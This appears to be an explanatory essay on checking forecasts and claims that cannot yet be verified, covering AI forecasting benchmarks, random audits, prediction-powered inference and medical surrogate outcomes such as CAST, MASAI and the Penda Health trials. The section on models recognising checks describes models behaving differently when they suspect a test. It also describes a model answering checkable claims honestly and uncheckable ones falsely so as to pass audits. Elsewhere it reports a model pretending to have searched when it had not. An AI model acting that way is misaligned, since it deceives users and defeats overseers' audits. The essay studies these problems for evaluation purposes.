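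Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. In series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall, it was +0.61. They found the same reversal in 1,339 real pre-vaccine measles seasons in American states, where the correlation was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

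Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. With COVID-19, the more capable models became the more accurate ones. With hyperinflation it made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of the 48 cases where they were asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

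The study shows that a model's good record on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that it can forecast how large something will become. A clinic or ministry that needs such forecasts should test them separately. The result does not mean that capable models are usually worse, because this scoring gives great weight to a few enormous misses. The study included no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

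### Replaying a world with one change

Testers can also change a simulated world and see what follows, so they can score causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues copied a frozen game, gave one civilisation 500 gold or a republican government, and played the altered version. When they told nine models about the change, each model's forecasts moved slightly closer on average to what happened in the altered game.

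*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds. For each change, the researchers also replayed the game unaltered and with a placebo, a change that should have little or no relevant effect. Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. The researchers scored the predicted sizes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting no effect. In the main setting, all 11 models scored below 0, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. The models changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes.

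Chance differences between replays limit the achievable score to about 0.39, but they cannot explain scores below 0. An AI system with a manual of the game's rules and regularities scored 0.13 from the same observations. If the weakness carries over to real policies, the city council should put more trust in a model's claim that patrols will reduce robberies than in its figure of 10%.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to infer hidden facts, such as which civilisations were the most aggressive. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring these facts. A model can therefore forecast well by extending trends, without a correct picture of what drives them.

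Overall scores on the benchmark correlated with scores on real forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, but each comparison included only four to six models. With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. When Li and colleagues pooled the comparisons, the correlation was 0.73 and significant. The pooled correlation may mostly reflect general ability, because the benchmark correlated about as strongly (0.76) with a general capability index.

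### What each method can rule out

| Method | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | At least one of the forecasts is wrong | All the forecasts may be wrong in a consistent way |
| Reciprocal scoring | The two groups disagree, so at least one is wrong | Both groups may share the same error |
| Backtest on events before the model's release | The model forecasts badly even with possible hints | The model may have known the answers |
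| Backtest on events after its release | The model forecasts recent events badly | Its forecasts may fail over longer periods |
| Model trained on old text | That model could not foresee later decades | The text may have leaked, and a modern model may differ |
| Simulated worlds | The model reasons badly about change in that world | Its skill may not carry over to the real world |

Some of these methods cover each other's weaknesses. A model that only repeats informed opinion could do well in reciprocal scoring and might also be consistent, but it would have no opinions to repeat about a new Freeciv game. A model that has memorised the past could do well in a careless backtest, but it would not do well on events after its release.

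Consistency checks and reciprocal scoring are the only methods here that the ministry can apply to the war forecast itself, and neither checks the forecast against an outcome. The backtests and simulations check forecasts against outcomes, but on other questions, so to use them the ministry has to assume that a forecaster that does well on those questions will also do well on this one.

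## Extending a track record to claims that have not been checked

Everyone who relies on a track record makes an assumption like the ministry's. They use a source's checked claims to judge its unchecked ones, so they must assume that the two groups are alike in whatever makes the source err, though they can differ in other ways. A model's record of forecasting wars on one continent is good evidence about its forecasts for another if it forecasts equally well on both, as it might for Africa and Asia. But if the model errs mainly over long periods, its record on one-month forecasts is weak evidence about its five-year forecasts, even for the same two countries.

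### Random audits

Suppose the researchers studying the blood protein have old samples from 5,000 people who later developed dementia, and need to know which disease caused it in each case. A model reads the medical records and names a cause for each person, which gives the researchers 5,000 claims. To check a claim fully, specialists must go through the patient's whole file and scans, and the researchers can get only 200 claims checked this way.

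Suppose also that 3,000 of the files are clear and the model is right about 95% of them, while the other 2,000 are patchy and it is right about 70%. Its overall accuracy is 85%. If the specialists start with the clear files, they will find an accuracy of about 95% in their 200 checks. Checking more of the clear files would make them more confident in the wrong figure. Starting with the claims that resolve first can mislead people in the same way, as with the long-range questions that can resolve early only as "yes".

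A random draw of 200 files would include about 120 clear and 80 patchy ones, so the expected result is 85%. A random draw makes the checked and unchecked claims alike on average in every respect, so the researchers don't need to know that patchy files cause errors. If they do know, they can draw 100 files of each kind at random and weight the two results by 60% and 40%. This is slightly more precise and shows that the model is much less reliable on patchy files. Anyone deciding about a patient with a patchy file should use the 70% figure, not the overall 85%.

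OpenAI has compared a random sample with a hand-picked one, although to predict a model's behaviour rather than its accuracy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. The hand-picked sample was a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts 54%.

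The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. One kind of misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their test setup and the real service. Testers must therefore reproduce the conditions in which the model answers questions, even when random selection can make the test questions similar to the real ones.

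### Combining a cheap grader with a few full checks

The researchers could also use a cheap grader, such as a second model that compares each named cause with a summary of the patient's file. If the grader passes 92% of the 5,000 claims, they cannot take that as the first model's accuracy, because the grader makes mistakes too. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct the figure with a small number of full checks.

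Let *f* be the grader's verdict on a claim (1 for pass, 0 for fail) and *Y* the result of a full check (1 for true, 0 for false). With *N* graded claims and *n* fully checked ones,

estimate = average of *f* over the *N* claims − average of (*f* − *Y*) over the *n* claims

standard error = √(σ²₍f−Y₎/*n* + σ²₍f₎/*N*)

where σ₍f−Y₎ is the standard deviation of the grader's errors and σ₍f₎ that of its verdicts. Suppose that among 200 randomly chosen claims, the grader passed 20 false ones and failed 6 true ones. It was too generous by 14 claims in 200, or 7 points, so the estimate is 92% − 7% = 85%. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.35, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 80–90%.

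In this example, the grader adds almost nothing. The specialists found 170 of the 200 claims true, which alone gives the same estimate of 85% and the same standard error of 2.5 points. A grader helps only if its errors vary less than the truth does. If it had passed 14 false claims and failed no true ones, it would still have overstated the share of true claims by 7 points, but the standard error would have fallen to 1.8 points. Without a grader, the researchers would need about 375 full checks to get a standard error that small. A consistent bias does no harm because the researchers can measure it with the full checks and subtract it.

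A poor grader can even make the estimate less precise than the full checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying *f* by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, the same reduction as about 35 extra checks would give.

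Researchers can calculate in advance how many checks they need. To reach a standard error of 1.5 points, they would need about 310 full checks with the better grader and 570 without one. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this calculation and warns that treating a model's predictions as full checks leads to samples that are too small.

The reduction in labelled data varies widely across real studies. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 images labelled by people instead of 449. In a study of income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 records instead of 6,653. When they took the predictions as true, the intervals missed the right answer in every application they tried.

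The basic formula requires the checked and unchecked claims to come from the same population. If the mix of cases differs in a known way, researchers can reweight the checked ones, as with the clear and patchy files. Angelopoulos and colleagues also used plankton images that people had labelled in 2013 to correct a computer's count for 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the images. That works if the computer confuses plankton with other matter equally often in both years. Reweighting can't help when the checked sample contains no cases of the kind that matters. For example, if a ministry's checked forecasts all cover a few months, reweighting them can't show how accurate its five-year forecasts are.

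### Training on poor labels or easy questions

Developers who want a model to answer hard questions must choose between buying many unreliable labels (the answers that a model trains on) and buying a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced a good label at $1 and an unreliable one, written by a much smaller model, at $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B on the unreliable labels first and then on the good ones, using ordinary language tasks with two possible answers.

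| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of poor labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When money was short, it was better to buy poor labels than good ones, because training on poor labels still moved the model roughly toward the right answers. Larger models needed fewer good labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a general knowledge exam after training on only ten. These models dated from 2024 and had probably been trained on similar tasks before. In an audit, unlike in training, poor labels cannot completely replace good ones, because nobody can measure the grader's bias without some full checks.

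When claims are slow to check, developers may not have even a few good labels, so they may train on questions people can already answer and hope that the skill carries over. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested whether it does on six sets of questions. They rated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of models, using a method from school testing, and divided each set into ten levels. After training on one level, models improved most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training.

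School grade, answer length and other measures that people use to judge difficulty mostly had little or no correlation with how difficult questions were for models. A track record on questions that people consider hard may therefore be a record on questions that are easy for a model, or the reverse.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Training on easier planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method tried except plain fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. But the harder problems were longer versions of the easier ones, and skills transferred much less well when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Five-year forecasts may differ from one-month forecasts in more than length, so skill at one-month forecasts may not transfer well to them.

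*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods under more realistic conditions. One method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on simple statements comparing two numbers, then uses it to judge harder claims. Others use no correct answers. When the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the methods were used to judge whether politicians' statements were true, almost all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

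The one good result came with a larger model, where the probe trained on number comparisons distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones fairly well (an AUC of 0.87). With a smaller model, the AUC was only 0.67. The researchers could measure this because they had the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the right answers, a method can fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about training on easier tasks, since nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to a task whose results they cannot evaluate.

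### A record that did not carry over

The repeated underestimates of AI progress mentioned earlier are an example of a good record that failed to transfer. Astral Codex Ten cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

Some experts count all the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one piece of bad luck, which greatly changes the probability. Twenty independent events that each have a 5% chance are practically certain not to all happen, but if they all depend on one cause, the chance that they all happen is 5%.

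A shared cause explains many misses in one year better than misses year after year, because forecasters can adjust after each miss. If an unbiased forecaster is equally likely to be too low or too high in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of being too low five years in a row is 1 in 32. Such a run is some evidence of a faulty method, but anyone who examined 30 subjects would expect to find about one by luck.

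Whichever explanation is right, correcting the forecasts is difficult. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't work, because the forecaster raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out what fast progress would imply. The ministry should ask whether the war forecast has the same weakness. Historical rates of war between neighbours are a reasonable starting point unless something such as a new weapon has changed how states deal with each other.

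### When a model can recognise a check

Unlike a frozen blood sample, a model's answer might change because someone is about to test it. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models can often recognise evaluations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their exact purpose. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the tests had obvious giveaways, such as questions written like an exam.

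Telling a model that it is in real use does not solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated that they were in a test 15–55% of the time.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that each model's activations distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of recognising the test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which replies would give one. The signal may partly reflect the style of the questions rather than recognition of a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it hasn't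 recognised one.

Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves in it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model that behaves differently in tests may only be doing what it thinks researchers expect, and is not necessarily scheming. None of these studies measured whether models give less accurate answers to questions that nobody can check.

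A random audit still works if every claim can be checked and the specialists draw the sample after the model has answered, because the model's answers then can't depend on which claims are chosen. But the audit mainly measures average accuracy and provides little assurance about the worst case. If ten of the 5,000 claims are false in the places where errors do the most damage, an audit of 200 has about a two-thirds chance of missing all ten. The specialists would have to check about 1,300 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

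The audit fails completely when some claims cannot be sampled and the model can tell which ones. Suppose specialists can check 4,000 of the claims this year but cannot check the other 1,000 for ten years. A model that answered the 4,000 accurately and the rest falsely would pass as often as an honest one, so by Bayes' rule, passing would not change the probability of deception, however many of the 4,000 the specialists checked.

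Testers can try to make checks harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues reused real conversations and brought three measures of test recognition to within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that a model's suspicion does less harm if the tasks are the same in tests and in real use, because the model would then be equally suspicious in both. The blood researchers could also keep an archive secret and use it to check claims that the model would expect to go unchecked for years. The ministry has no such archive for the future, and the model can tell from its question about war within five years when the answer will be known.

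## Testing medical claims with proxies and trials

Besides their archives, medical researchers have another advantage over the foreign ministry. They can give a new test or treatment to some people and not to others. Archives and trials together let them check a claim in stages, well before the last outcome is known.

For the blood protein, they would start with retrospective data, such as frozen samples. They would then fix the cutoff for a "high" level and repeat the analysis on an independent group of patients, ideally from another hospital so that the two studies don't share errors.

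So far, the claim is only a prediction. Patients want to know whether the test and any treatment that follows will make them healthier. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of AI for reading heart recordings, notes that high diagnostic accuracy does not by itself improve patients' outcomes. An accurate test does not help patients if doctors ignore the result or have no treatment to offer.

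Whether the test helps is a causal question, and the best way to answer it is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the test or treatment. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, as in a random audit. But the outcome that matters may take years, so researchers often rely first on a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used in place of the later one. Long follow-up comes last and shows whether a benefit lasts and whether late harms appear.

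### What makes a surrogate valid

A measurement can predict an outcome well and still be a bad surrogate for it. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but washing off the stains would not prevent the cancer.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. Let *Z* be the treatment a patient gets, *S* the surrogate and *T* the outcome that matters. The surrogate must carry information about the outcome, and it must also satisfy

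P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

In words, once someone knows a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient had does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate reflects all of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

For example, suppose that 10% of heart patients with many irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. Without treatment, 80% of patients have many irregular heartbeats, so 8.8% die. A drug reduces that 80% to 20%. If Prentice's condition holds, only 5.2% of treated patients will die. But suppose the drug also kills an extra 5% of patients in some other way. Then 10.2% die, more than without treatment, even though the drug reduced irregular heartbeats as intended. The condition fails because the drug raises the risk of death among patients with few irregular heartbeats from 4% to 9%.

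To test the condition, researchers need a trial that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. Once they have one, they no longer need the surrogate for that treatment, so it can save time only for later ones. But a later drug may have side effects that the earlier ones lacked, and researchers have the least reason to assume that an old surrogate still applies when a drug works in an entirely new way. With many trials, researchers can also check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome.

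### The heartbeat drugs

The heart example resembles a real case. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its organisers first gave patients the drugs. For this comparison, they took only the patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

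The original observation about irregular beats was correct, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs could also set off fatal heart rhythms, which nobody could detect by counting irregular beats. A very large study that measured only irregular beats would have made doctors more confident in a lethal treatment.

### Cancer drugs approved on early measurements

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to give *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or the time before the disease gets worse. The manufacturer is supposed to run further trials to confirm the benefit.

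In 2015, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad reviewed all 54 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted from 2008 to 2012. The agency based 36 of them, some accelerated and some regular, on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for 5 of the 36 and had failed to show it for 18. Nobody had reported the effect on survival for the other 13.

In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff studied a later group of 46 accelerated approvals, granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed in 20 cases (43%) that the drug helped patients live longer or better. But the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without such evidence, usually because the drug had again done well on a surrogate.

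The remaining drugs may still have helped patients. Some confirmatory trials were too small to detect a modest gain in survival, and patients in the control group often took the new drug later, which hides its benefit. But some drugs did fail. In one trial, bevacizumab doubled the median time before advanced breast cancer got worse, from 5.9 to 11.8 months, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2008, although patients in the trial did not live significantly longer. Later trials found a smaller delay and still no gain in survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

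### A drug against a target that AI proposed

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and gets steadily worse, and no available treatment reverses it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how researchers used AI to choose a protein, TNIK, as a target for treating the disease, and then to design a molecule that blocks it, later named rentosertib. Getting from the choice of target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, and the researchers then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. At that stage, the evidence that blocking TNIK would help patients came from laboratory and animal experiments.

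*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo.

A secondary result attracted attention. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 on placebo, it fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6). If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference of about 119 ml has a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. The highest dose also had the best result of the three, which makes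 exaggeration more likely.

Lung capacity after 12 weeks is a surrogate for longer survival or years of easier breathing, and it has misled researchers in this disease before. In 2018, a 12-week trial of another drug, ziritaxestat, reported that among 23 patients, lung capacity rose by 8 ml on the drug and fell by 87 ml on placebo. The next two trials enrolled 1,306 patients and found no benefit over a year. The sponsors stopped them early because the drug's expected benefits no longer justified its risks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that a third drug, bexotegrast, also slowed the loss of lung capacity over 12 weeks. Its developer abandoned the next trial in 2025 after a safety review.

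Xu and colleagues call for larger and longer trials. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a second trial of rentosertib, also lasting 12 weeks, with 60 American patients. A good result would make chance a less likely explanation for the improvement, but it could not show that the improvement lasts for a year. *AI Meets IPF*, written by the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, when the first trial came out, acknowledged that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

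So far, AI has shortened the search for a candidate drug, but researchers still need a year or more to see whether patients keep their lung capacity.

### Breast screening, one outcome at a time

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on old mammograms from 429 women with *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible on the mammograms and whether the system had marked the right place.

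A retrospective study like this can show how many missed cancers the system would have flagged, but not whether a radiologist who saw the flag would have recalled the woman for more tests, or how a radiologist's attention changes after months of working with AI.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested that in practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its organisers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

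| Published | Result with AI, compared with standard reading | What people still had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% less reading; 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 | That the system was not missing dangerous cancers |
| 2025 | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000, compared with 5.0 | That the extra cancers were worth finding |
| 2026 | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 | That fewer women would die of breast cancer |

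The first results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference in detection was not quite significant (p = 0.052) and that the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. That was already useful for a hospital short of radiologists. The full detection results then showed a clear 29% increase.

Detecting more cancers can lead to unnecessary surgery, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests real benefit. But harmless cancers are also mostly small and confined to the breast, so this is weak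 evidence against overdiagnosis.

Interval cancers are a better test. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should surface between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. They had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, and the whole interval is below that limit, so AI passed. The result shows that AI-supported reading is very unlikely to be much worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers, since the difference was only about 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women.

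They also report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, counting interval cancers as missed. The increase was significant, but the share would have risen even if all the extra cancers were harmless. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. If interval cancers had not fallen, the share caught would still have risen from 74% to 78%. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Comparing the number of cancers found in each group at later screenings would help distinguish these from overdiagnosed cancers.

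The headline of ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) is stronger than the data support. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types and the standard group had 59, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The software also changed during the five years of waiting. MASAI tested version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that buys the newer version has to assume that the trial's result still applies. The comparison makes that assumption reasonable,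 but it is retrospective, like the evidence the field had in 2021.

### Better records at Penda Health

Most patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

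*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Their ratings showed 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

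The doctors judged the notes without seeing the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than they would by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

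Penda also telephoned patients after eight days, and fewer than 40% responded. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of care. Of those who got an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Using return visits as a surrogate for good care would therefore reward bad prescriptions. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

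In July 2025, then, anyone adopting the tool to improve patients' health had to assume that fewer recorded errors led to better health. A second trial to test this was already under way. Its sponsor, the health organisation PATH (2025), had announced it in March, and the Gates Foundation funded it.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers over 12 weeks. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures without knowing who had used AI.

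Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The results differ in direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics and clinicians, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while another supplied 2% and 13%. The within-clinic estimates favoured AI in 14 of 16 clinics. But the 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so even the adjusted result is compatible with no benefit.

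The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, detecting it would take about 40,000 patients by the formula given earlier, four times as many as they had. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that studying deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

The second trial confirmed the first study's main finding. A different panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds that it considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. The panel also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate. It remains unproven that better records lead to better health for patients. A clinic with limited money should treat the tool as a cheap way to improve records ($0.04 per patient for the model itself) that may also prevent a few treatment failures.

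The two studies also differed in how strongly managers encouraged clinicians to use the tool. Penda coached its clinicians during the main part of the first study and showed them how they ranked. In the preceding month, treatment errors had fallen by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. The randomised trial added no incentives, and clinicians disregarded 23% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed.

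Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The tool may well have changed that child's life. Individual cases like this can give a different impression from the trial's result, but they are compatible with it, because the trial was too small to detect a benefit to a few patients in 1,000.

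### A trial that counted deaths

Few trials of medical AI have tried to measure deaths. In 2024, the cardiologist Eric Topol co-wrote a review of all 88 published randomised trials. He reports in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none had reducing deaths as its main goal. Most used intermediate results, such as finding a polyp in the colon.

Studies on old records had shown that AI models could predict deaths from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, but people had to assume that doctors could do something useful with the predictions. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption in a trial at two Taiwanese hospitals, using a model that estimates a patient's risk of death from their ECG.

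The researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 doctors to usual care or to a system that warned the doctor when a patient's risk score was very high, as it was for about one patient in ten. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the usual-care group. If the groups were about equal in size, the alert group had roughly 56 fewer deaths. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99).

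Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the alerts caused it, and these patients also got more intensive care. But cardiac deaths among them fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a difference of only about 17 deaths, so most of the deaths apparently prevented were not cardiac. An alert might prompt doctors to look more closely at a patient and find other problems, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths. Some of the researchers may also profit from sales of the system.

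Another trial of AI-read ECGs, however, found almost no difference in deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a model for detecting a weakly pumping heart. The death rate was 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). About 17% of patients in each group had an ultrasound scan of the heart, so the AI had hardly changed what doctors did, and there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

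A hospital considering the first system no longer has to rely on a surrogate, which is a large improvement on the retrospective evidence. But the trial result only just reached significance, came from two hospitals, and has no agreed explanation. A second trial elsewhere would be more useful than a longer follow-up of the same patients.

### Lives lost by waiting

A critic could object that waiting for a second trial would lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose hospitals that together admit 100,000 similar patients a year wait two years for the results. If the alert works as well as the Taiwanese trial suggests, about 1,400 patients will die whom the alert would have saved. The range based on the trial's 95% interval is about 90 to 2,600.

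In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues showed that eight trials with 2,432 patients had established by 1973 that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, saved lives after a heart attack. Researchers then enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, and many of those patients did not get the drug. Accelerated approval came about largely because people with AIDS were dying while they waited for new drugs.

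People usually reply by citing the heartbeat drugs. Some doctors thought it unethical for CAST to give patients a placebo because they believed the drugs were saving lives. More of their patients would have lived if they had waited for the trial. The ziritaxestat and bevacizumab results are further reasons not to trust an early measurement.

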